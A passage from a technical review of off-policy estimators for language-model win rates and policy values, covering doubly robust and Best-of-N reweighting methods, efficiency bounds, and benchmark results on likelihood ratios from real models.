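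The condition that ĝ's values for the two orders add up to one is easy to overlook. Xu and colleagues remark that setting ĝ to zero turns their estimator into plain reweighting, but this violates the condition, and their formula then converges to W − ½, which in the example is 0.09 instead of 0.59. An AI judge that favours the first position causes a smaller version of the same problem. If its probabilities for the two orders add up to 1.1 on average, the estimate is 0.05 too high. Querying the judge in both orders and replacing ĝ(x, y, y') with ½[ĝ(x, y, y') + 1 − ĝ(x, y', y)] corrects this.

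A developer who evaluates a new version of its own model often knows the reference probabilities exactly. The estimator is then unbiased even if the preference model is poor, and the preference model serves only to reduce variance. Lin and colleagues make the same point about randomised experiments, where the researcher chooses the probabilities.

### When both models are wrong

If neither model is exactly right, and ĝ still satisfies the condition on the two orders, the bias is

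E[ ( ŵ(Y⁽¹⁾) − w(Y⁽¹⁾) ) × ( g − ĝ ) ]

The bias is a product of the ratio errors and the preference errors, so each error matters only where the other is also present. Suppose that in the three-response example we wrongly believe the reference probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and use a preference model that always predicts one half. The direct method gives 0.5, and plain reweighting gives 0.49. The doubly robust estimate is 0.55, which is closer to the true value of 0.59. If both errors were half as large, its bias would be a quarter as large, about 0.01.

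Combining two wrong models can also increase the error. For example, suppose the preference model is off by only 0.02, but the ratios are too high by 100 for the 5% of reference responses where that model underestimates g. The correction then adds a bias of 0.05 × 100 × 0.02 = 0.1, while the direct method would be off by at most 0.02. The average weight would be about 6, which should lead an analyst to reject the ratios, but smaller errors are harder to notice.

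Xu and colleagues' main theorem expresses the mean squared error of the doubly robust estimator as a minimum plus three terms. Two of them are extra variance from the errors in each model, and shrink faster than 1/n as those errors shrink. The third is the squared bias, which is of the order of

‖ĝ − g‖² × ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖²

where π̂_ref is the estimated reference policy and ‖·‖ is the root mean squared size. More comparisons reduce this term only if they also improve the models. It becomes negligible if the product of the two unsquared errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, for example if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Each model can therefore learn much more slowly than the win-rate estimate itself converges.

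### The efficiency bound

The minimum in the theorem is the *semiparametric efficiency bound*, the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples without assumptions about the form of g. ("Well-behaved" excludes estimators that do unusually well for one particular truth by doing badly for others near it.) Write h(x, y') for the probability that a response from π beats y'. The bound per comparison is

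Var( ½[ h(X, Y⁽¹⁾) + h(X, Y⁽²⁾) ] ) + ¼ E[ (w₁ − w₂)² g(1 − g) ]

The first term comes from which prompts and opponents happened to be in the data, and the second from the randomness of the labels. In the three-response example, the terms are 0.006 and 0.056, so the bound is 0.062.

| Estimator | Converges to | Variance per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
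| Plain reweighting | 0.590 | 0.189 | 1,900 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.519 | 0.108 | 1,100 |
| Centred at one half | 0.590 | 0.071 | 710 |
| Self-normalised | 0.590 | 0.066 | 660 |
| Doubly robust, perfect preference model | 0.590 | 0.062 | 620 |

In the example, a perfect preference model improves little on self-normalisation because the labels are hard to predict. The variance of the centred estimator has ¼ where the bound has g(1 − g). If raters agree 95% of the time, g(1 − g) is 0.0475, so a good preference model can remove about four fifths of the label variance, but it removes none if raters are split evenly.

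The bound treats the reference policy as unknown. If we can still generate responses from it, we can compare the target's responses with many new opponents instead of the two stored ones, as Schweisthal and colleagues do. With enough new opponents, only the variation between prompts remains in the first term. The example has one prompt, so that term becomes zero and the bound falls to 0.056. Assuming the Bradley–Terry model could lower the bound further, but could also bias the estimate if the model is wrong.

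To reach the bound and compute a valid confidence interval, we should use different labels to fit ĝ and to correct it. A preference model that has memorised the labels makes no errors on them, so the correction disappears and the estimate reduces to the direct method with an overfitted model. *Cross-fitting* avoids this by splitting the data, fitting the models on one part, evaluating them on the other, and then swapping the parts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists cross-fitting among the conditions for the usual interval, along with finite variance, adequate overlap between the policies and the product condition on the errors. Evaluators rarely do this kind of analysis, and *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) observes that benchmarks such as AlpacaEval report win rates without it.

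### Estimating unknown reference probabilities

When the reference policy's probabilities are unknown, Xu and colleagues estimate them by fine-tuning a model on the stored responses. This works because fine-tuning raises the probability of the text it trains on. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the fine-tuned model approaches the policy that generated the responses.

Estimated reference probabilities can give a lower variance than the true ones. If we replace the reference probabilities in the three-response example with the observed frequencies of A, B and C, the variance of plain reweighting falls from 0.189 to 0.070. When C is overrepresented by chance, its estimated probability rises and its weight falls, which offsets the overrepresentation. Lin and colleagues mention this benefit as a reason to estimate the probabilities even in an experiment where they are known.

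The trick depends on responses recurring, which long ones almost never do. A fine-tuned model has to generalise, and its small errors compound over tokens. If it overestimates each token's probability by 1%, as it might for text it has trained on, the weight of a 500-token response is too small by a factor of about 145. Random errors also compound. If token errors are independent and the chi-square divergence of π̂_ref from π_ref is 0.01 per token, the error ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ is about 12 over 500 tokens. Multiplying this by a preference error of 0.1 gives 1.2, which is too large to rule out any win rate. Double robustness with a fine-tuned reference model is therefore most convincing for short responses, or when the preference model is good enough by itself.

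Best-of-N policies offer a way around the problem. Schweisthal and colleagues show that the ratio depends only on how a response's score ranks among reference responses. If a fraction F of reference responses score lower, and responses don't repeat or tie, then

w = N × F^(N−1)

Under Best-of-4, a response that scores above 90% of the others has a ratio of 4 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.9. We can estimate the ratio without token probabilities by sampling from the reference model and ranking the scores. An unbiased estimate needs at least N − 1 extra samples per prompt.

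### Large ratios remain a problem

The correction in the doubly robust estimator still contains the ratios, so the estimator's variance grows with them. For the enthusiastic policy with indifferent raters, the efficiency bound is χ²/8, or about 350,000 per comparison. Even with a perfect preference model, a standard error of 0.01 would take about 3.5 billion comparisons.

Xu and colleagues' theorem also depends on B, the uniform bound on the ratios. The main statement absorbs B into its constants, but the proof shows that the extra variance terms grow in proportion to B^(3/2) and the squared bias in proportion to B². The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee when B is very large.

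*Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) states a formula, due to Jiang and Li, that adds a reweighted correction to the prediction at each step of a sequence instead of once at the end. This helps when the environment is unpredictable, because each correction removes some of the randomness before the ratios grow further. But adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so with a consistent prediction model the intermediate corrections are all zero, and the formula reduces to the version for whole responses.

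Poor overlap also makes the doubly robust estimator look more reliable than it is. Its correction can fix the preference model's errors only on responses in the data. When a dataset in the enthusiastic example lacks the target policy's typical responses, the estimate stays close to the direct method's, and its standard error doesn't reflect the uncorrected errors.

Schweisthal and colleagues observed this kind of overconfidence when estimating the accuracy of Best-of-N policies on school mathematics problems. At N = 256, the 3,973 stored answers had an effective sample size of about 25. Doubly robust estimates had a smaller root mean squared error than reweighting alone in all six combinations of language model and scoring model (in the best case, 0.040 compared with 0.198). But their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time, compared with 92% to 95% for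 reweighting alone.

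## Controlled experiments with a known true value

To measure an estimate's error, we need the true value, which nobody knows exactly when the raters are human. Three groups have therefore tested reweighting in settings where they could calculate the true value another way, usually by using a program as the judge.

### Choosing among seven responses

The earliest of these tests uses the ranked lists of Bhargava and colleagues. Each prompt has L possible responses, and a policy draws K of them in turn, without repeats. The test estimates the policy's value, which is the probability that the rater's favourite is the response the policy drew first, rather than a win rate. In the three-response example with K = 2, the target policy has a value of 0.54 but a win rate of 0.59, because its first choice is judged against its own second choice.

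The basic estimator sums the weights π(list) / π_ref(list) of the lists whose first response was the favourite, then divides by the total number of lists.

The set-based version weights only the set S of responses, and replaces the observed order with the probability that π would have put the favourite first:

[ probability of S under π / probability of S under π_ref ] × π(favourite first | S)

In the example, the list weights run from 0.25 to 4 and the set weights from 0.31 to 3.2. The gain is larger for longer lists. When K = L, every list contains the same responses, so the set weight is always 1, even though seven responses can form 5,040 different lists.

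The published formula for the last factor has an error. Bhargava and colleagues divide the favourite's probability by the total probability of the responses in S, which matches their sampling scheme only when K = L. If the target policy in the example draws A and B, it draws A first with probability 0.47, but the formula gives 0.40. The set-based estimate therefore converges to 0.571 instead of 0.541. Adding the list probabilities gives the correct factor and removes the bias.

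They first tested the estimators on simulated problems with seven responses per prompt. In each of 50 runs, they generated a reference policy that roughly followed the raters' tastes and perturbed it to get five target policies. By default, the data consisted of 3,000 lists of two responses. When the preference model had the right form, the doubly robust estimator with set weights had the smallest error, followed by the one with list weights. Plain list weighting was the worst method when the lists contained all seven responses. Noise in the preference model's inputs made the direct method less accurate than reweighting, while the doubly robust estimators were less affected.

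The same paper then used real text, with 500 prompts from Nectar, a public dataset that has seven chatbot responses to each prompt. The reference policy was Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, and the targets were mixtures that chose responses according to Meta's Llama 3 with probability α and according to Phi-3 otherwise. α controls the difficulty. For a single draw, w − 1 under the mixture is α times its value under pure Llama 3, so the chi-square divergence grows with α².

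Plain list weighting had the largest error at every list length. Set weighting was best for lists of three or more. The direct method did well for pairs because, as Bhargava and colleagues explain, the preference between the best two responses was close to one half for most prompts, so a constant guess of one half was nearly right and the weights only added variance. But a method that returns one half for every policy can't help a developer choose between policies, so a small absolute error on such data is weak evidence in favour of the direct method.

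The Nectar test also avoids the main difficulty with long responses. Each policy picks from the seven stored responses instead of generating its own. Bhargava and colleagues rescale each policy's probabilities for these responses to add up to one, so any factor common to all seven cancels. For example, if Llama 3 gave each of seven 200-token responses 1.1²⁰⁰ times the probability that Phi-3 gave it, the ratios for the full texts would be about 2 × 10⁸, but the rescaled ratios would all be 1.

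### Film reviews with a classifier as the rater

Xu and colleagues estimated an actual win rate for models that wrote their own text. Their reference policy was GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters from the research group EleutherAI, which they fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews from the website IMDb. It wrote two completions from the first five words of a review, and a sentiment classifier replaced the rater. Each completion's reward was the classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. The Bradley–Terry model converted the difference between the two rewards into a preference probability, from which they sampled the label. They then trained the target policy on these comparisons.

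To find the true win rate, they had both policies complete 25,000 new openings and averaged the classifier's preference probabilities. The result was 0.681, with a standard error of at most 0.003.

The experiments tested the doubly robust estimator with all four combinations of right and wrong preference models and reference probabilities. The wrong preference model was a random number between 0 and 1, and the wrong reference probabilities came from GPT-Neo before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error with both inputs wrong was much larger than in the other three cases and hardly fell beyond 800 comparisons. With both inputs right, the mean squared error was close to zero at 1,500 comparisons.

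The paper gives exact figures for a second version of the experiment, which used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Converted to root mean squared errors, they are:

| Preference model | Reference probabilities | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
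| Wrong | Wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

The error in the third row keeps falling, as double robustness predicts. The error in the second row levelled off near 0.13, although six times as much data would have cut it from 0.158 to about 0.065 if the estimator were unbiased. Clipping is probably the cause. These runs clipped the ratios at 100 when the reference probabilities were right and at 40 when they were wrong. Clipped ratios are wrong even when the reference probabilities are right, and the second row's preference model is useless, so neither input is right. The first row avoids this problem because its preference model is exact.

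Xu and colleagues report no separate result for plain reweighting, but the second row is a close substitute. Its random predictions average one half, so it is nearly the same as the estimator centred at one half, with about a third more label noise.

Even in the first row, the doubly robust estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.020, although it used the function that generated the labels. An estimate from 3,000 fresh labels would have an error of at most 0.009, whatever the win rate. Each old comparison was therefore worth less than a quarter of a fresh label.

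We can also use this row to put a lower bound on how much the ratios vary. At 500 comparisons, the variance per comparison was about 1.1. Differences between prompts and opponents, and the sampling of eight responses per prompt, can explain at most 0.28 of that. The rest must come from label noise multiplied by the ratios, which requires a chi-square divergence of at least about 6. The paper doesn't give the length of the completions, so we can't convert this into a divergence per token.

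### Where the Best-of-N ratio comes from

With Best-of-N policies we can avoid token probabilities altogether. The reference model writes N responses and a score selects one of them. Let F(y) be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The selected response scores no higher than y exactly when all N candidates do, which has probability F^N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, subtract the probability that all N score strictly lower:

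π_N(y|x) = F^N − (F⁻)^N

If different responses always have different scores, then π_ref(y|x) is F − F⁻. Schweisthal and colleagues divide one by the other to get the likelihood ratio:

w = [ F^N − (F⁻)^N ] / (F − F⁻) = F^(N−1) + F^(N−2) F⁻ + … + (F⁻)^(N−1)

The sum has N terms, each at most 1, so the ratio is at most N. When responses are long, any single one is very improbable, so F and F⁻ are almost equal and the sum is approximately N × F^(N−1), the formula from the last section.

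F is then spread evenly between 0 and 1 for reference responses, so the second moment is a simple integral:

E_ref[w²] = ∫ N² F^(2N−2) dF = N² / (2N − 1)

We can find the win rate the same way if the score used to select the response also determines the winner of each comparison. A response then beats a random opponent with probability F, so the win rate is the integral of N F^(N−1) × F, which is N/(N+1). This is because the N candidates and the opponent's response are N + 1 draws from the same model, and each is equally likely to be the best.

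| N | Largest ratio | Second moment | Win rate under the selecting score | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.01, indifferent raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.667 | 830 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 0.800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 16 | 8.26 | 0.941 | 18,000 |
| 256 | 256 | 128 | 0.996 | 320,000 |

The last column is for plain two-sided reweighting. Using fresh labels instead would require 2,500 comparisons at any N. None of these figures depends on response length.

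Repeated responses lower the win rate. Beirami and colleagues show that N/(N+1) is an upper bound in general. Suppose a model has two possible responses, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time. If ties count as half a win, its Best-of-N policy can't exceed 0.75 however large N is, because its opponent, the original model, gives the good response half the time.

Raters may also disagree with the score. In the three-response example, suppose the score ranks C above B and B above A. The Best-of-2 policy then returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.39 and 0.36. Its win rate is 0.64 according to the score but only 0.56 according to the raters.

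Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a score's quality by the rate ε at which it disagrees with the true reward about which of two responses drawn from the reference policy is better. A tie in only one of the two rankings counts as half a disagreement. Because no importance ratio exceeds N, selection can multiply the disagreement rate by at most N, so the true win rate is at least N/(N+1) − Nε. With ε = 0.01, this guarantees a win rate of at least 0.81 for Best-of-8 but nothing for Best-of-256. For large N, we can't determine the win rate from the score alone and need labels.

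### Estimating the ratio from a pool of samples

Schweisthal and colleagues designed their estimator for models that return text without probabilities. Each record holds a prompt, one logged response and a numerical reward for it, such as 1 for a correct answer. The estimator's two parts both use a pool of M extra responses to the same prompt. The analyst generates and scores these responses but doesn't have them graded.

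We estimate the ratio for the logged response by counting how many pool responses score lower. Suppose N is 4 and the logged response scores higher than nine of the ten pool responses. If we pick three of the ten at random, all three score lower with probability (9 × 8 × 7) / (10 × 9 × 8) = 0.7. Multiplying by N gives an unbiased estimate of the ratio, 2.8. Substituting 0.9 for F in 4F³ would give 2.9, but that method overestimates the ratio on average, because cubing a noisy estimate exaggerates its upward errors more than its downward ones.

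We also need the direct method's estimate, which is the average predicted reward of the response that Best-of-N would select. The logged response and the pool make 11 responses, which form 330 different groups of four. The highest-scoring response wins in 120 of these groups, the next in 84, the next in 56, and so on. Multiplying each response's predicted reward by its number of wins, adding the results, and dividing by 330 gives the same average as running Best-of-4 on every group.

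The estimate for the prompt is this average plus the ratio times the prediction error on the logged response. Suppose the average is 0.7, the ratio is 2.8, and the logged response has a predicted reward of 0.8 but is wrong, so its actual reward is 0. The estimate is then 0.7 + 2.8 × (0 − 0.8) = −1.54. The policy's estimated value is the average of these estimates over all prompts.

This estimator doesn't need the product condition from the last section, because its ratios contain random error but are right on average. A small pool only makes the estimate less precise. For N = 256, the variance was 34% higher with 256 extra responses per prompt than with an unlimited pool, and 2% higher with 4,096. The same pool can be used for every value of N up to M + 1.

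### Results on simulated rewards and school mathematics

The simulated problem had 24 possible responses. The reference policy gave one of 16 common responses 96% of the time, and each of these earned a reward with a probability of roughly 0.55 to 0.85. The other eight responses were rare and earned a reward with a probability of roughly 0.05 to 0.25. The score overrated the rare responses by 0.65, so the best of them outranked every common response. As a result, Best-of-256 did worse than the reference policy by 0.39, although Best-of-8 did better by 0.07.

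Schweisthal and colleagues ran 300 repetitions with 4,096 records each. In the runs below, the reward predictor overrated the rare responses by 0.4.

| N | Estimator | Absolute bias | Width of 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Direct method | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0% |
| 8 | Reweighting | 0.002 | 0.097 | 94.0% |
| 8 | Doubly robust | 0.001 | 0.052 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Direct method | 0.369 | 0.004 | 0% |
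| 256 | Reweighting | 0.002 | 0.377 | 88.7% |
| 256 | Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.455 | 94.0% |

At N = 256, the doubly robust interval was wider than the interval for reweighting alone. Best-of-256 mostly selects rare responses with a true reward near 0.25 and a predicted reward near 0.65. When such a response has an observed reward of 0, reweighting alone multiplies its large importance ratio by 0, but the doubly robust correction multiplies it by −0.65. A misleading predictor can therefore make the estimate less precise than using no predictor. With a correct predictor, the doubly robust estimator's variance was close to the efficiency bound, while the variance of reweighting alone was up to 4.9 times the bound.

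The experiment on real models used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Three small language models each wrote 512 answers to every problem, and a program graded every answer, so the researchers could calculate the true accuracy of each Best-of-N policy. They then hid all but one grade per problem, on 3,973 problems, and repeated this 500 times for each combination of language model and score.

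At N = 256, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than reweighting alone in all six combinations, but the direct method was more accurate still. Its root mean squared error ranged from 0.013 to 0.097, compared with 0.040 to 0.102 for the doubly robust estimator. The direct method was biased, and from N = 4 upwards its 95% intervals never contained the true value, but at N = 256 its bias was smaller than the doubly robust estimator's random error. In the two combinations where the direct method was least accurate, the two methods' errors were fairly close. In the other four, the doubly robust estimator would have needed roughly seven to ten times as many graded problems to match the direct method's accuracy. At small N, the doubly robust estimator's random error was much lower, so the direct method's bias mattered more.

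Judging by these errors, the reweighted data contained little information compared with fresh grades. Grading k new Best-of-256 answers would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25/k. By this measure, the 3,973 old grades were worth at most 10 new ones with reweighting alone, and at most about 160 with the doubly robust estimator. Theory predicts a loss of this kind, since dividing 3,973 by the second moment of 128 gives an effective sample size of 31, close to the observed 25.

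Choosing N from such noisy estimates is risky. For Qwen3.5-4B and one of the scores, every tested N above 1 lowered accuracy. Picking the N with the highest doubly robust estimate was harmful in 73% of repetitions, because the largest estimate often has the largest upward error. Schweisthal and colleagues also tried a cautious rule that chooses an N above 1 only if a lower confidence bound on the improvement is above zero. This reduced harmful choices to 14% with the doubly robust estimate, and to 1% with reweighting alone, which had wider confidence intervals.

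### From rewards to win rates

All these tests used one response and one reward per record. An appendix to the same paper derives a version for win rates but doesn't test it. The model that supplies the Best-of-N candidates must have written Y⁽¹⁾, and Y⁽²⁾ must be an independent draw from the opponent. Each comparison then contributes

m̂(X) + ŵ(Y⁽¹⁾) × [ Z − ĝ(X, Y⁽¹⁾, Y⁽²⁾) ]

m̂(X) is the preference model's estimate of the win rate on that prompt. To compute it, we run Best-of-N on new samples, pair each selected response with a new response from the opponent, and average the model's predictions. If the opponent wrote Y⁽²⁾, we need only the rank of Y⁽¹⁾ among reference responses to compute the weight. Otherwise, the weight includes a second ratio, which we can't compute from ranks in general.

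This formula reweights only one of the two responses. If both came from the same model, we could rank both and use the two-sided correction of Xu and colleagues. When labels are equally noisy for all pairs, the label noise contributes the label variance multiplied by N²/(2N−1) in the one-sided form and by half the chi-square divergence in the two-sided form. For Best-of-4, these factors are 2.29 and 0.64.

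The results for the ratios should carry over to win rates, since they depend on how responses rank and not on who judges them. The results for the whole estimator may not carry over, because raters disagree with each other. A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so a perfect predictor would leave no error to reweight. With preferences, even a perfect model leaves the raters' disagreement in the correction, multiplied by the ratios.

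### Why these settings suit reweighting

Each experiment limited the ratios differently. When a policy picks from a menu of seven fixed responses, the second moment of the ratio is at most one divided by the smallest reference probability. If that probability is 0.01, the second moment can't exceed 100, however long the responses are. A short review continuation has fewer token ratios to multiply, and Xu and colleagues also clipped the product. They acknowledge that variance may remain a problem when the two policies differ substantially. In Best-of-N, the selection rule caps the ratio.

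We can't expect such a bound for other policies. Sriraman and Block consider uniformly bounded ratios unlikely for a good comparison policy, because modern models write long responses. Developers sometimes train a model to imitate the Best-of-N policy so that it needs to write only one response. An exact imitation would keep the bound, but small differences in wording can accumulate over the tokens, as they can in a model trained with a KL penalty, and break the bound.

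The experiments support the theory more firmly than any particular use of it. With ratios that were right on average, reweighting had almost no bias in the simulated Best-of-N problem, even when the reward predictor was badly wrong. Only Xu and colleagues estimated a win rate from comparisons between texts that a model had written freely. Their accurate results relied on the exact function that produced the labels. When they replaced that function with random numbers, the error on the larger model stayed near 0.13, too large to distinguish a win rate of 0.6 from one of 0.5.

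## Likelihood ratios measured on real language models

Chatbot responses are often several hundred tokens long, and the likelihood ratio between two different models is not bounded as it was in the controlled experiments. In a December 2025 benchmark, Landesberg and Narayan computed the ratios for such responses and tested 13 estimators on them.

### The Arena benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan took 5,000 opening messages from Chatbot Arena and had five policies answer each one.

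- *Base*, the reference policy, was Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, instructed to be a helpful assistant.
- *Clone* was the same model with the same instruction but a different random seed.
- *Premium* was a larger model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.
- *Parallel universe* was the base model, told to imagine many versions of its response and give the one that most improves the user's life.
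- *Unhelpful* was the base model, told to confuse and mislead the user.

They dropped 39 prompts with missing or unusable probabilities, which left 4,961. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated every response from 0 to 100, and they used each policy's average rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, as its true value. The outcome is therefore a quality score for a single response, not a win over an opponent. The ratios don't depend on the outcome, so they would be the same in a study of win rates, but the estimators' accuracy might differ.

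The estimators used ratings from GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper judge, along with GPT-5's ratings for 5% to 100% of the sample. Each estimator ran 1,250 times on samples of 500 to about 5,000 prompts. Landesberg and Narayan distribute the software they tested, so they have an interest in the results, although the doubly robust estimators they expected to perform best did not.

| Estimator | Root mean squared error | Pairs of policies ranked correctly | Best policy identified |
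|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised reweighting | 0.160 | 38% | 9% |
| Reweighting with stabilised weights | 0.025 | 47% | 19% |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 0.046 | 78% | 46% |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | 0.022 | 91% | 81% |
| Direct method, raw judge scores | 0.083 | 91% | 80% |
| Direct method, calibrated judge | 0.022 | 92% | 84% |
| Direct method, calibrated for length too | 0.026 | 94% | 90% |

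The error column leaves out the unhelpful policy, while the ranking columns include all five policies. Neither form of reweighting beat guessing, which would rank half the pairs correctly and identify the best policy 20% of the time.

### How uneven the ratios were

The raw weights ranged from about 10⁻¹³⁰ to 10². Over 300 tokens, the smallest weight requires only that the target policy give each token, on average, 37% of the probability the reference policy gives it.

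| Policy | Effective sample size, raw weights | Effective sample size, stabilised weights | Target-typicality coverage | Bound factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Parallel universe | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

For the three policies that really differed from base, the 4,961 responses had an effective sample size of only 20 to 35 equally weighted responses. Changing the system prompt reduced it as much as switching to a model almost six times as large.

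Random error alone would leave self-normalised reweighting near 50% on pairs, so its 38% suggests a systematic error too. Response length is one possible cause. On the reference policy's own responses, the log ratio is negative on average and tends to fall with every token, so the largest weights tend to go to short responses, whose quality may differ from that of the rest.

### A lower bound on the error

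Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with their lower bound on the standard error, which they call *coverage-limited efficiency*. As before, α and β are the target and reference policies' probabilities for a set of responses, and σ is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome Y for any fixed prompt and response in the set.

The variance of wY has two sources: the same response can get different outcomes, and different responses have different weights and average outcomes. Dropping the second source can only lower the total:

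Var(wY) ≥ E_ref[ w² Var(Y | x, y) ]

If we keep only the responses in the set, where the outcome's variance is at least σ², we get

Var(wY) ≥ σ² E_ref[ w² × 1(response in the set) ]

Within the set the ratio averages α/β, so its mean square there is (α/β)² × (1 + χ²), where χ² compares the two policies within the set. Multiplying by β, dividing by n and taking the square root gives

standard error ≥ σ × (α/√β) × √(1 + χ²) / √n

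For example, suppose a set contains 90% of the target policy's responses but only 1% of the reference policy's. With σ = 0.4 and 5,000 records, the standard error is at least 0.05, even if the ratios are equal throughout the set. The two-sided form reduces such lower bounds by a factor of about 1.4 when the ratios are large.

To choose the set that the bound requires, Landesberg and Narayan compute each response's average *surprisal* per token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability under the target policy, divided by its length. They set a threshold that 90% of the target's own responses fall below. *Target-typicality coverage* is the share of stored responses below the same threshold. They advise against reweighting when coverage is under 70%, a cutoff they chose for detecting differences of about 0.02 with some 5,000 prompts, and only the clone met it.

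This check clearly flags the enthusiastic policy, whose coverage is about 0.3%, but it misses the policy that gives a fixed refusal half the time and otherwise answers like the reference policy. All of that policy's refusals have low surprisal, so the set consists of the refusals and about four fifths of the ordinary answers. Coverage is then about 80%, which passes the check even though the stored data contain no refusals.

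The bound factor in the table is α/√β times √(1 + χ²). Coverage contributes little to it, since α/√β is only 2.1 for the premium policy and 1.3 for the parallel-universe policy. The rest comes from uneven ratios inside the set. An estimate of the factor from n responses can't exceed 0.9√n, which is 63 here. The parallel-universe policy's estimate of 60.5 is close to that limit, so a single response must hold nearly all the weight in its set, and the true factor may be far larger.

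The bound is weak in this benchmark because σ is close to zero. The reweighted outcomes were calibrated scores from a judge running at temperature 0, which gives the same response nearly the same score each time. The large errors came from variation between responses, which the derivation leaves out. The bound would be stronger with human comparisons. If every response in the set wins with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, σ is at least 0.4. The premium policy's factor then implies a standard error of at least 0.135 for the one-sided form, compared with at most 0.007 for the same number of fresh labels.

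A simulation in the same paper supports the coverage explanation for raw weights by showing that reweighting can fail on long responses even when the probabilities are exact. The simulated responses had 25 to 400 independent tokens. For the medium and large policy changes, target-typicality coverage fell from above 80% to below 1% as responses lengthened, and the error of reweighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The direct method's error stayed near 0.01.

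### Why stabilised weights ranked policies at random

Landesberg and Narayan tried to rescue reweighting by *stabilising* the weights. Their procedure replaces each raw weight with a function of the judge's score:

1. Fit one step function that never falls as the score rises, and another that never rises, to the raw weights.
2. Optionally add a third candidate, a constant weight of 1.
3. Mix the candidates in the proportions that minimise the variance of the weighted outcomes.
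4. Rescale the weights to average 1 and, by default, limit their variance to 1.

If the expected outcome depends only on the judge's score, averaging the weights of all responses with the same score lowers the variance without changing the expected estimate. The ideal weight is then the probability of that score under the target policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

But here the step functions had to learn this ratio from raw weights with an effective sample size of only a few dozen responses, and the mixing step favours low variance without penalising bias. A constant weight usually has low variance, but it makes every policy's estimate equal to the base policy's average. The default limit on the variance also guarantees an effective sample size of at least 50%, so the high values in the table don't show that the method worked.

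Landesberg and Narayan's coverage explanation for the poor ranking relies on a bound that assumes the weights are the true ratios. Constant weights give the estimate a small standard error even when coverage is poor, but they bias it. We can check whether bias explains the results. When the weights average 1, the estimate equals the base policy's average score plus the covariance of the weights and scores, and that covariance can't exceed the product of their standard deviations.

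For the unhelpful policy, an effective sample size of 84.6% means that the weights have a standard deviation of 0.43. The ordinary policies score about 0.75, and scores between 0 and 1 with that average also have a standard deviation of at most 0.43. With these weights, the estimate can therefore be at most about 0.19 below 0.75, whatever the pattern of scores. That puts it at about 0.56 or higher, while the policy's true value is below 0.5.

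The error column also fits this explanation. Stabilised reweighting had an error of 0.025, almost as low as the direct method's, because that column covers only policies whose quality is close to base's. An estimator that always returned base's average would also have a small error on those policies, even though it would rank them at random.

The doubly robust results are hard to interpret for a different reason. The correction in Xu and colleagues' estimator compares a rater's label with a prediction, but in this benchmark it compares two versions of the same calibrated judge, one fitted to all the available GPT-5 ratings and one to part of them. The two versions differ little, and comparing them can't reveal errors they share. The near tie with the direct method is therefore weak evidence of how a doubly robust estimator would perform with actual labels.

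### What the clone reveals

The clone is identical to the base policy, so every ratio should be exactly 1 and the effective sample size should be 100%. It was 26%. Poor coverage can't be the reason, so the computed probabilities must have been wrong. Possible causes, according to Landesberg and Narayan, are mismatched tokenisation, a hosting service that returns different values for the same request, and rounding in the sums of log-probabilities.

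Errors of this size matter even for an identical model. The two-sided estimate of the clone's win rate against base should be exactly 0.5, but with ratios this uneven and raters who have no preference, its variance would be 0.70 per comparison, almost three times that of a fresh label.

We can use the clone to estimate how much of the other policies' loss in effective sample size came from wrong probabilities. If the errors are independent of the true ratios, they divide the effective sample size by a constant factor, 3.8 for the clone. Removing errors of the same size would raise the other three policies' effective sample sizes from 0.4–0.7% to only 1.5–2.7%, so most of their loss would come from real differences between the policies. This assumes that the errors were similar for every policy, which is least certain for premium because it is a different model.

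Landesberg and Narayan say they can't cleanly separate the two causes. They argue that if wrong probabilities were the only problem, stabilisation should have improved the ranking more. That doesn't follow, because weights close to 1 remove the differences between policies whether or not the original probabilities were right.

The same errors may have affected target-typicality coverage, which should be 90% for an identical model but was 79.6%. Sampling error is less than one percentage point, so the other coverage figures may also be off by several points.

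Some scoring mistakes would not show up in the clone's ratio. All five policies sampled at temperature 0.7 without truncation, so support was complete. If a service scores text at temperature 1 instead, both probabilities in that ratio are wrong in the same way, so it is still 1, but the ratios for other policies are wrong. The average raw weight might reveal the error, but the published diagnostics use weights rescaled to average 1.

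### How small errors compound

Reinforcement learning systems have a similar problem because they usually generate responses with one program and train on them with another. Han and Hu explain that the two programs can give different token probabilities for the same model parameters, because one is built to generate text quickly and the other to compute gradients.

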